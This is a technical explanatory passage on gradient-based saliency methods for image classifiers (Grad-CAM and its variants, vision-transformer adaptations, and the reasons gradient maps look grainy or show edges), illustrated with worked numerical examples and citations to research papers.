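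Grad-CAM also has trouble with thin objects. Selvaraju and colleagues used its maps to train a network to outline objects, and in one of their examples the network missed the bicycles. They suggest that a 14 × 14 map is too coarse to capture such thin shapes.

A coarse map is enough for some purposes. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. A map with 196 scores could show this because a face and a white coat are several cells apart. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. With a more balanced training set of the same size, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%.

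### What averaging the gradients loses

A single weight per feature map implies that the feature matters equally everywhere. The 2 × 2 example shows what happens when it doesn't. Let the derivatives for map 1 be [[−0.4, 0.8], [0.6, 1.0]], which average 0.5, and those for map 2 be [[−0.5, 0.3], [−0.2, −0.6]], which average −0.25. The weights and the Grad-CAM map are the same as before. Multiplying each value by its own derivative gives a different result:

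| Position | Weighted sum (Grad-CAM) | Value × own derivative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top left | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Top right | −0.25 | 0.3 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1.2 |
| Bottom right | −0.75 | −1.8 |

Grad-CAM marks the top left cell, where the active feature lowers the logit, and leaves out the top right cell, where it raises the logit.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed using the right-hand column. HiResCAM multiplies each feature map by its derivatives position by position, adds up the products, and then applies the ReLU. If only one fully connected layer follows the feature maps, the derivatives are that layer's weights, and the products are the terms that the network adds up to get the logit. In the example, the logit would be −0.7 plus a constant, while the Grad-CAM column adds up to +0.5.

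HiResCAM is input-times-gradient applied to a late layer. Draelos and Carin note that the two methods are identical when applied at the pixels. The same formula can therefore give a clean or grainy map, depending on the layer.

Draelos and Carin showed paid raters 250 pairs of maps, each with one map from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM. The raters judged the Grad-CAM map smoother or rounder more often for all 20 object classes, and they usually judged it bigger. In maps for lung abnormalities on chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. In photographs, however, Grad-CAM overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines. Draelos and Carin attribute this to Grad-CAM's maps tending to spread beyond the regions that the network used, so a better fit to the object is not evidence of a more faithful map.

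In the last layer of a standard ResNet, average pooling gives every position in a feature map the same derivative, so averaging the gradients loses nothing, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps. Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling from their networks to compare the methods. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's smoothness therefore comes entirely from the late layer and the interpolation, not from averaging. Before the ReLU, the 49 scores add up exactly to the logit minus the final layer's constant. However, they divide the logit among positions in the feature maps, and each position draws on a large part of the image.

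Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM address other consequences of averaging the gradients. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) noticed in *Grad-CAM++* that features covering a small area fade. In their example, three feature maps with 80 positions each are active at 15, 4 and 2 positions, and the derivative is 1 wherever a map is active and 0 elsewhere. The weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the largest part of the object appears 7.5 times as bright as the smallest. To correct for this, Grad-CAM++ keeps only the positive derivatives and multiplies each by its own coefficient.

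Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found errors in the derivation of these coefficients. When they computed the coefficients for VGG16 on 10,000 images, nearly all were close to 1/2, with rare outliers as extreme as −1.4 million. If the coefficient is the same everywhere, the correction disappears and the weights in the example return to the ratio 15 : 4 : 2. Lerma and Lucas conclude that Grad-CAM++ does better than Grad-CAM mainly because it discards negative derivatives. Some Grad-CAM software also discards them, so two programs can give different Grad-CAM maps for the same network.

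Discarding negative derivatives can make the map highlight features that lower the logit. In the 2 × 2 example, the weights become 0.6 and 0.075, both positive, so the map now marks the bottom right cell, where the active feature lowers the logit most.

In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues wanted usable maps from earlier layers, whose finer grids can show more detail. A single weight per feature map works badly in those layers because a feature map that responds to vertical edges, for example, is active on both the bird and the fence behind it, and one weight cannot keep the bird and drop the fence. LayerCAM gives each position in a feature map its own weight, the positive part of its derivative, and then combines the maps from several layers. In the 2 × 2 example, its map equals HiResCAM's because only one feature is active in each cell. If two features contributed +0.5 and −0.4 in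 the same cell, HiResCAM would give 0.1 and LayerCAM would give 0.5.

Weighting each position separately brings irregular derivatives back into the map. *Poly-CAM* (2022) combines several layers without using gradients, to avoid their noise. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues instead keep only the strongest spatial patterns in the derivatives. In single-layer maps of brain scans, the tumour's share of the map's score divided by its share of the image was 1.65 for Grad-CAM, 2.02 for HiResCAM and 2.19 for their method. They acknowledge that the gain comes from concentrating the map, which makes it somewhat less faithful to the gradient.

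### Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map can locate a cat but cannot show whether its stripes or its ears mattered. To recover this detail, Selvaraju and colleagues also introduced Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a map from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient map but passes a derivative back through a ReLU only if both the derivative and the ReLU's input are positive.

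The product, called Guided Grad-CAM, shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes sharply and almost nothing of the dog beside it. In a test with 90 image-category pairs, people were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone when identifying which of two objects a map was meant to explain.

Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for "cat" and "dog", so Grad-CAM determines which object Guided Grad-CAM highlights. All the fine lines come from guided backpropagation, and multiplying by the coarse map doesn't smooth them. For example, if neighbouring pixels score 4 and 1 and the coarse map is 0.5 at both, the results are 2 and 0.5, which have the same relative contrast. The stripes are therefore weak evidence that the network used stripes. Guided Grad-CAM also fails randomisation tests, which check whether a map changes when the network's weights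 do.

### Moving Grad-CAM to a vision transformer

A ViT has no convolutional feature maps, but Grad-CAM can use its patch tokens instead. The user drops the class token, which has no position, and arranges the patch tokens in a grid that matches their patches' positions in the image. In ViT-Base, the grid is 14 × 14 with 768 numbers per cell, which Grad-CAM can treat as 768 feature maps. The cells are half as wide as those in ResNet-50.

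Grad-CAM gives a blank map if it is applied to the last layer's output, the obvious counterpart of the last feature maps. Only the class token goes on to the classifier, so the derivatives for all the patch tokens are zero, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. The patch tokens that enter the last layer do affect the logit, because the class token draws on them through attention, so they are the latest ones that Grad-CAM can use.

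It is less certain that a late token still describes its own patch. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) computes Grad-CAM from a late attention block and states that this requires the tokens to be spatially coherent, as positions in a convolutional network are. Convolutional networks get this coherence from their small filters, but nothing enforces it in a ViT because attention can move information between any two patches. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) warns that late tokens may match their original positions less closely than earlier ones do, and that the choice of layer can substantially change the map. The 14 × 14 grid comes from reshaping the tokens, so it isn't evidence that the model keeps its information arranged that way.

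Chefer and colleagues compared their own relevance method with Grad-CAM, which worked best for them when applied to the last layer's attention map instead of the tokens. They took the class token's row of attention weights and dropped its weight on itself. In ViT-Base, this leaves 196 weights per head, or a 14 × 14 map for each of the 12 heads. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* notes that implementations either treat the heads as separate feature maps or merge them first. The remaining steps are the same as for a convolutional network.

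This version shows which patch tokens the class token drew on in the last layer. It leaves out attention in the 11 earlier layers, where those tokens took in information from other patches. Chefer and colleagues compared several existing methods on photographs of two objects, and only Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for the two classes. They found its maps unconvincing, however, and it scored well below their own method.

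*Attention Guided CAM* (Leem and Seo, 2024) uses the class token's attention in every layer. It multiplies each attention value by the positive part of its derivative and adds up the products over all layers and heads. Leem and Seo also try to remove isolated bright patches, often on a plain background, a kind of noise that Grad-CAM seldom shows on convolutional networks. They attribute these patches to the softmax, which exaggerates differences between attention scores. For example, it turns scores of 4, 2 and 0 into 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Only when computing the map, they replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score separately to a value between 0 and 1. The same scores then become 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50. Their argument that the map remains faithful assumes that attention scores vary smoothly, which is least plausible at the peaks they want to remove.

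## Why does the gradient of an image classifier vary so much from pixel to pixel?

Grad-CAM's backward pass stops at a late layer, while a gradient map's continues through the earlier layers to the pixels. Those layers make the derivatives vary more from pixel to pixel in two ways. Small changes in brightness switch ReLUs on and off, and each switch changes the derivatives of all the pixels that feed into that ReLU. Strided filters and pooling, which shrink the feature maps, pass more of the derivative to some positions than to others.

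### ReLUs make the derivative jump

A network built from convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling is piecewise linear. As long as no ReLU switches on or off and the maximum in each pooling window stays in the same position, the logit is a linear function of the pixels, so its derivatives are constant. When a ReLU switches or a maximum moves, the derivatives jump to new values.

Consider a row of five pixels whose brightness alternates between 0.50 and 0.51, which looks like an even grey. The first layer subtracts the right-hand neighbour from each of the first four pixels and applies a ReLU to each difference. The logit is the sum of the four results.

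| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness, first image | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Derivative | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Brightness, second image | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Derivative | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Derivative without ReLUs, both images | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the first image only the second and fourth ReLUs are on, and in the second image only the first and third. The logit is 0.02 for both images and no pixel changes by more than 0.01, but the derivatives for the three middle pixels change sign from one image to the other. Without the ReLUs, the differences would add up to pixel 1 minus pixel 5, so the derivatives for the middle pixels would be zero. With the ReLUs, the derivatives would still be +1 and −1 even if the brightness varied by only 0.0001, so texture too faint to notice can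 produce grain as strong as that from visible texture.

*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather-forecasting networks, writes the gradient as a sum over all paths from an input number to the output, of which a large network has a great many. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU on the path is off or a max-pooling layer picks a different position. Which paths contribute therefore depends on the image, even though the weights don't. Neighbouring pixels feed mostly the same units but through different weights, so when a unit switches on or off, their derivatives change by different amounts.

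*SmoothGrad* shows the strength of this effect in a real classifier by plotting the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values as a faint random pattern (standard deviation 0.01) is gradually added to a photograph. The first and last images look identical, and the network classifies every image in between correctly, yet the three derivatives swing widely. Each derivative is plotted as a fraction of the largest one in that image, so the swings are not just changes in the overall size of the gradient.

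The plot follows one pixel through many images, so it doesn't directly explain grain, which is variation between pixels in a single image. *SmoothGrad* calls the link a conjecture. It is plausible in a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position. The surroundings of two neighbouring pixels differ only slightly, as two nearly identical images do. If a slight change in the image can change a derivative sharply, moving over by one pixel probably can too. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still attributes the noise to fluctuating ReLU gradients, but adds that it is uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model. Another hypothesis is that features irrelevant to the class pass through the ReLUs, and derivatives flow back through them.

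Taking a derivative also magnifies small, rapid changes. Suppose the logit contains a ripple of 0.01 × sin(100x), where x is a pixel's value. The ripple adds or subtracts at most 0.01, but its slope swings between −1 and +1. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, prove that the gradient amplifies such components in proportion to their frequency, and offer this as a further reason why gradient maps look scattered. Frequency in their proof means how rapidly the logit oscillates as a pixel's value changes, not how rapidly anything varies across the image, so the ripples again produce visible grain only if neighbouring pixels are at different points of the ripple.

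### Depth and shattered gradients

The derivative changes more abruptly in deeper networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the derivatives of untrained networks at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Each network had one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per layer. With one hidden layer, the derivatives formed a random walk, in which each value is close to the one before, because crossing one ReLU's threshold adds or removes only one of 200 small terms. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

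They explain this by counting open paths. Suppose half of the units in each layer are on for any given image, and a quarter are on for both images in a pair. At each layer, a path that is open for the first image then has a one-in-two chance of being open for the second. After L layers, the two images share only 1/2ᴸ of their open paths, and this fraction is also the correlation between their derivatives. It is 0.5 after one layer and about 0.001 after ten.

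Skip connections, the shortcuts in a ResNet, slow this decay by carrying part of the derivative past the ReLUs. Most ResNets also use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over a batch of images. With both, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. For a ResNet with 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network multiplies each layer's output by 0.1 before adding it to the shortcut. Without shortcuts, the correlation at the same depth is practically zero. They also found that in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the derivatives for different images lost their common structure much faster with depth when the network had no shortcuts.

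All these networks were untrained, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tested trained networks and measured the variation within each map. Their measure, the expected frequency, is the average of a map's spatial frequencies, weighted by the power at each one. A higher value means a grainier map.

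One paper compared small convolutional networks that differed only in their activation function. Some used ReLU and others used softplus, (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βx)), which is a ReLU with a rounded corner. At β = 0.9, softplus's slope rises gradually from 0.1 to 0.9 as the input goes from about −2.4 to +2.4, whereas ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the expected frequency of the gradient map was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with softplus, in the paper's units. Three other tests, with smaller images, showed the same trend. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path, produced maps that were just as grainy, with expected frequencies of 0.396 with ReLU and 0.205 with softplus.

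This is the most direct evidence that the sharp corner of the ReLU matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of switching, because a network trained with softplus also learns a different function. To make the networks comparable, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training on Imagenette at 60% accuracy. When they let training continue, the smoother networks ended up less accurate. Some of the grain that disappeared may therefore have come from fine detail that the ReLU networks learned to use.

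In the same experiments, depth had little effect on the grain, skip connections had a slight effect, and batch normalisation increased it significantly. These results fit poorly with the idea that shattering explains the grain in trained networks, and Mehrpanah and colleagues don't resolve the conflict. However, they compared neighbouring pixels after training, while Balduzzi and colleagues compared different images before training. The batch normalisation result does agree with Balduzzi and colleagues' observation that, without it, units deep in a network tend to be either on for every input, and so act like linear units, or off for every input, as if they were missing. With batch normalisation, most are on for about half the inputs, so there is much more switching.

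### Strides treat neighbouring pixels differently

Grain can also arise without any switching. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 16 × 16 image in which every pixel is 1. A single filter with weights [[1, 1], [1, −1]] passes over the image with a stride of 2, and the output is the sum of the results.

The filter's windows do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights, and that weight is its derivative. The bottom right pixel in every window gets −1 and the other three get +1, so 64 of the 256 pixels get −1 and 192 get +1. The −1s form a regular grid of dots, known as a checkerboard pattern. The image is uniform, so the pattern can only come from the filter and its stride. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by each of the four weights in turn, and its derivative would be 1 +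 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

Filters with a stride of 2 can make the gradient uneven even when their windows overlap. A 3 × 3 filter with this stride covers some pixels four times, some twice and some only once. Even if all nine weights were 1, the derivatives would form a repeating pattern of 4s, 2s and 1s. A 1 × 1 filter with a stride of 2 is the extreme case, because it uses only one position in four. *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) points out that ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain such filters. The positions that these filters skip can get a derivative only through the other branch of the same block.

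The derivatives describe the network correctly. In the 16 × 16 example, brightening one of the −1 pixels lowers the output, and brightening the pixel next to it raises it. But this pattern is an accident of where the filter's grid falls on the photograph. If the photograph moved one pixel to the left, each part of the object would be multiplied by a different weight.

Averaging the derivatives of neighbouring pixels removes the pattern. In *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, Kinoshita and Kiya (2020) inserted a fixed smoothing layer before each strided convolution, which mixes the derivatives of neighbouring positions during backpropagation. In the example, any 2 × 2 group of pixels contains three +1s and one −1, so averaging over such groups gives every pixel away from the border the same derivative, 0.5.

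The smoothing layer also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 81.2% to 86.2% for ResNet-18 and from 85.2% to 86.3% for ResNet-101. Kinoshita and Kiya conclude that checkerboard patterns in the gradients had been harming training, but the layer also blurs the feature maps in the forward pass, which could improve accuracy by itself.

Max-pooling passes the gradient to only one position in each window, and a small change in the input can switch which position receives it. Suppose a 2 × 2 window holds the values 0.80, 0.79, 0.30 and 0.10, and the derivative from the layer above is 4. Max-pooling gives 4 to the first position and 0 to the others, while average pooling would give 1 to each. If the second value then rises by 0.02, max-pooling moves the whole 4 to that position, although the window's output has changed by only 0.01.

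### Tracing the fine grain through the layers

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured where in a trained network the pixel-to-pixel variation arises. They used a Fourier transform, which expresses a map as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that span the image to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. They averaged the strength of the patterns at each frequency over 1,000 images and fitted a line to the result. The more steeply the line falls, the more the broad patterns dominate the fine ones.

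On ResNet-50, methods that backpropagate to the pixels produced maps with the most fine detail, followed by Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Maps from methods that cover or perturb parts of the image and record the change in output had the least detail. Some of this difference is built into the methods. For example, occlusion covers one region at a time and gives every pixel in it the same score, so its maps cannot be grainy.

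As the derivatives passed back through ResNet-50, their spectrum stayed fairly stable within each block of layers and became flatter at each downsampling step between blocks. The pattern was nearly the same in an untrained ResNet-50. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced the downsampling steps with average pooling, the derivatives contained much less fine detail, although some remained.

They attribute the jumps to max-pooling. In the ResNet, however, the replacement also removed strided convolutions, so that comparison does not separate the two effects. Their experiments on VGG16 avoid this problem because that network shrinks its feature maps only by max-pooling. In the backward pass, the derivatives became grainier at each max-pooling layer, and the convolutions that came next smoothed them again. Average pooling removed fine detail instead of adding it. Max-pooling with a stride of 1,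 which does not shrink the map, added less grain than max-pooling with a stride of 2, while a stride of 4 was no worse than 2. Keeping only the largest value in each window and skipping positions therefore both seem to contribute.

Untrained networks have not learned anything about images, so if their maps contain as much fine detail as those of trained networks, the architecture alone can account for that amount. But two maps with equal shares of fine detail can differ in where that detail appears, so some of the detail in a trained network's map could still depend on what the network has learned.

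The layer-by-layer results are also hard to reconcile with the softplus experiment, since the ReLUs are inside the blocks, where the spectrum hardly changed. One experiment varied the downsampling and the other varied the activation function, so neither shows how much of the pixel-to-pixel variation in an ordinary network comes from each.

### Does a smoothed gradient still describe the network?

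Muzellec and colleagues tested whether the gradient's fine detail helps predict the network's behaviour. They used the linear approximation behind the gradient map, which says that after a small change ε to the image, the output should be about F(x) + ε·∇F(x). They removed more and more of the high frequencies from the gradient and measured the prediction error. Even with only the broadest patterns left, the error stayed close to that of the original gradient. It was clearly higher when they replaced the gradient with zeros, random noise or a shuffled copy of itself. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and on a ViT, the errors with zeros or a shuffled gradient were about ten times those with the most heavily filtered gradient.

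Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the gradient's high frequencies are uninformative, but that depends on which changes one wants to predict. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have derivatives of +3 and −1, and the filter replaces both with their average, +1. If both pixels brighten by 0.1, the original and filtered derivatives both predict that the classifier's output will rise by 0.2. If the first brightens by 0.1 and the second darkens by 0.1, the original derivatives predict a rise of 0.4 and the filtered ones predict no change. A filtered gradient can therefore predict the response to broad changes in an image very well but miss the response to fine ones.

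Their method for improving maps, FORGrad, applies the same kind of filter. For each combination of network and attribution method, they tried a range of cut-off frequencies on 1,280 ImageNet images and kept the one that gave the highest faithfulness, which they define as the insertion score minus the deletion score. They then tested the filter on 1,280 other images. For input-times-gradient and integrated gradients, the filter acts on the derivatives before they are multiplied by the pixel values.

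| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |

On ResNet-50, the filter brought integrated gradients level with Grad-CAM, which scored 0.31. It added little time, raising the total for 100 gradient maps from 0.78 to 0.89 seconds. The best of the slower methods, RISE, which covers random parts of the image thousands of times, scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds. Filtering the finished map helped less, raising integrated gradients only to 0.26, probably because the filter then blurs the photograph's detail, which the multiplication has already put into the map. On ConvNeXt, the filter made integrated gradients worse.

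*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods, includes FORGrad versions of the gradient methods and repeats the claim that pooling probably causes their poor scores on convolutional networks.

The gains on ResNet-50 partly reflect how the test works. Muzellec and colleagues also scored random maps, some with a single blob in a random place and some with the same pixels scattered over the image. On the deletion test, where lower is better, the scattered maps scored 0.138 and the blob maps 0.205. The real gradient map scored 0.127, only slightly better than the scattered maps. Deleting pixels spread over the whole image damages it efficiently wherever they fall, so the deletion test favors any grainy map. The gradient map's advantage came almost entirely from the insertion test, where it scored 0.316 and the random maps scored less than 0.19.

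Smoothing improves the insertion score too. When the experiment was repeated with random noise replacing the pixels instead of a constant, smoothing raised the gradient map's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, while its deletion score worsened slightly, from 0.08 to 0.09. The insertion score for integrated gradients was only 0.06 before smoothing and 0.07 after. Smoothing therefore helps identify regions that are sufficient for recognition, but there is little sign that it helps find the pixels whose removal does the most harm.

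A third test replaced random sets of pixels and checked whether the fall in output matched those pixels' scores. The filter made no real difference here, with the gradient map going from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues argue that this test favours fine-grained maps, since random scatter scored 0.31 and random blobs 0.14. The results of both tests evidently depend on how coarse a map is as well as on what it marks.

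### Repairing the strided layers

A filter removes fine detail whatever its source. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt and colleagues instead changed the strided convolutions that produce the checkerboard. They worked with maps computed at hidden layers, which have finer grids than Grad-CAM's usual layer, and compared three remedies:

- The backward hook changes only the backward pass. It makes four copies of a strided layer's derivatives, shifts three of them by one position (across, down, or both) and averages all four.
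- The forward hook runs the strided layer four times on shifted inputs and averages the outputs, so it also changes the network's predictions.
- The bilinear surrogate replaces the strided layer with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth shrinking step between them. Herdt and colleagues trained these convolutions to reproduce the original layer's output and left the rest of the network unchanged.

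They measured the grain by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring scores after bringing the maps to a common scale. The results for gradient maps on ResNet-50, averaged over layers, were:

| Remedy | Reduction in total variation | Accuracy on ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 76.15% |
| Bilinear surrogate | 8.2% | 76.05% |
| Backward hook | 13.2% | 76.15% |
| Forward hook | 16.3% | 73.00% |

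The surrogate is nearly as accurate as the original network, but the forward hook can reduce accuracy sharply, as it did on ResNet-34, from 73.29% to 53.25%.

The regular pattern disappeared from the hidden layers in the example images, but the total variation fell by only 8% to 16% on ResNet-50. Most of the difference between neighbouring scores in those layers therefore came from something else, such as real changes in the evidence or the switching of ReLUs. The remedies also did not change the first strided layer. On ResNet-34, the checkerboard was strong in the deeper hidden layers but not visible in the pixel-level map. This fits Muzellec and colleagues' finding that the convolutions in VGG16 smoothed the derivatives between one pooling layer and the next.

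The deletion and insertion tests gave conflicting results again. Averaged over the ImageNet networks and their hidden layers, DeepLIFT maps made on the surrogate scored 2.14% higher on insertion than those made on the original network, which is better, and 11.8% higher on deletion, which is worse. For the backward hook, the figures were 0.84% and 16.2%. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network relies more on the positions that its strides favour, while the surrogate uses all positions more evenly. If so, deleting the dots of the checkerboard impairs the original network more than deleting the positions between them, and a map without the dots doesn't show this difference.

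### Why a vision transformer behaves differently

FORGrad improved the gradient methods much less on the ViT than on ResNet-50. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the ViT's lack of max-pooling and strides, which leaves less fine grain to remove, and suspect that something else also contributes in transformers. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found less grain in a ViT, with an expected frequency of 0.222 compared with 0.263 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ViTs normally use GELU, which is smoother than ReLU, but that does not explain the difference. On Imagenette, the expected frequency was 0.239 for a ViT with ReLU and 0.248 for one with GELU, so the smoother activation gave a slightly grainier map.

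A ViT does have one large stride, because cutting an image into 16 × 16 patches and applying the same linear map to each is equivalent to a convolution with 16 × 16 filters and a stride of 16. As in the 2 × 2 example, the windows do not overlap, so each pixel is multiplied only by the weights for its position in the patch. No activation function comes between the pixels and the token, so the derivative with respect to a colour value is a weighted sum of the derivatives with respect to the token's 768 entries. For a given position and colour channel, the weights are the same in every patch.

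Within each patch of a vision transformer's input, how much the derivatives vary from pixel to pixel depends on how smooth the learned patch-embedding weights are. The derivatives can change abruptly at the border between two patches because the pixels on either side belong to different tokens. Differences between tokens arise in the later layers, where attention and layer normalisation also affect the derivatives.

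## Why do the maps show edges, and why are the edges noisy?

ReLUs and pooling make the derivatives jump from pixel to pixel, yet many maps also show a recognisable outline of the bird. Part of this outline comes from the network's filters, many of which respond to changes in brightness, so the derivatives near an edge can differ from those in the flat areas around it. Input-times-gradient also multiplies the derivatives by the photograph, and integrated gradients multiplies them by the photograph's difference from a baseline. This copies the photograph's light and dark areas into the scores, whatever the network has learned.

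### A row of six pixels

A row of six pixels is enough to separate these effects. The left half is dark and the right half is bright, and neighbouring pixels within each half differ by 0.01, which is too faint to notice. The network subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, applies a ReLU to each difference and adds up the results. The differences are 0.01, −0.01, 0.60, −0.01 and 0.01, so the output is 0.01 + 0.60 + 0.01 = 0.62, of which 0.60 comes from the edge.

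| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Gradient | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Input-times-gradient | −0.20 | +0.21 | −0.20 | +0.80 | −0.79 | +0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | −0.20 | +0.21 | −0.20 | +0.80 | −0.79 | +0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, mid-grey baseline (0.5) | +0.30 | −0.29 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.29 | +0.30 |
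| Integrated gradients, white baseline | +0.80 | −0.79 | +0.80 | −0.20 | +0.21 | −0.20 |

The gradient is as large in the flat areas as at the edge, because a ReLU that is on passes the derivative back unchanged.

The input-times-gradient scores add up to 0.62, as they should in a network without biases, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same scores. But much larger scores nearly cancel to produce this total. Pixels 5 and 6 get −0.79 and +0.80, although the difference between the two pixels adds only 0.01 to the output. The bright side looks noisiest, even though its texture is no stronger than the dark side's.

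If the display shows only magnitudes, the scores become 0.20, 0.21, 0.20, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.80, which are the pixel values. The map then has a sharp edge in the right place, and the network does respond to that edge. But the gradient's magnitude is 1 everywhere, so the edge in the map comes entirely from multiplying by the pixel values. With a mid-grey baseline, every magnitude is about 0.30 and the edge disappears. With a white baseline, the dark side becomes the noisy one. The signed scores add up to 0.62 with all of these baselines.

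*XRAI* (2019) describes a method that scores whole regions of an image. The method runs integrated gradients from both a black and a white baseline so that dark and bright pixels can both get high scores. In the six-pixel example, averaging the two maps gives exactly the mid-grey row. Using both baselines removes the bias towards bright pixels, but the signs still alternate.

The information about the edge is in pairs of pixels. Adding each pixel's signed score to its right-hand neighbour's gives 0.01, 0.01, 0.60, 0.01 and 0.01 for all three baselines, with the edge in the right place and at the right size. Adding the magnitudes of the black-baseline scores instead gives 0.41, 0.41, 1.00, 1.59 and 1.59. The signed sums are this clean only because this network compares two pixels at a time, while real networks combine filters of many widths. *XRAI* reports that in photographs, too, the scores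 on either side of a thin edge are often related, so its regions include the edges instead of stopping at them.

### Why an outline looks ragged

An outline in a photograph crosses many rows of pixels. Suppose the next row down has almost the same edge, but the faint texture on the bright side is shifted by one pixel:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
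| Brightness | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Gradient | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Input-times-gradient | −0.20 | +0.21 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.80 | 0 |

Pixel 4, on the bright side of the edge, now scores 0 instead of 0.80, although its brightness has changed by only 0.01. The ReLU for the edge is on in both rows and gives pixel 4 a derivative of +1. In the new row, the ReLU for the difference between pixels 4 and 5 is also on and gives pixel 4 a derivative of −1, which cancels the +1. The edge is steady from row to row, but the texture beside it has the same weight in the gradient, so the bright side of the outline appears in some rows of the map and is missing from others.

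### Edges from untrained filters

If the flat areas were perfectly flat, only the ReLU for the edge would be on, and the gradient would be 0, 0, −1, +1, 0, 0, which is a clean outline even without any training.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) analyses a two-dimensional version of this network. It passes one 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The filter covers each pixel away from the image border in nine positions. The derivative of the output with respect to that pixel is the sum of the filter's nine weights, leaving out those for positions where the ReLU is off. In a uniform area the filter gives the same result everywhere, so the nine ReLUs are either all on or all off, and every pixel gets the same derivative. Near an edge some are on and others off, so the derivative differs and the edge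 shows up in the map.

With a random filter, this network's maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers, but they don't prove it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes an example in a full-sized network. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, and when the network's weights are random, the averaged map turns into "a noisy edge detector" rather than complete noise.

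In trained networks, however, the gradient is not reliably larger at edges. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compared gradient size with edge strength, pixel by pixel and on logarithmic scales, over 10,000 images. The correlation was −0.45 for ordinary networks, so the gradient tended to be smaller where the edges were stronger. It was +0.56 for robust networks, which can withstand tiny changes to the image that are designed to mislead them.

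The comparison counted every edge in the image, including those of irrelevant objects. The six-pixel example would imply no correlation for ordinary networks, so it doesn't fully explain the negative correlation. But if the gradient of an ordinary network is weaker at edges, the clear outlines in input-times-gradient and integrated-gradients maps probably come more from the photograph than from the derivatives.

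### Randomising the weights and the labels

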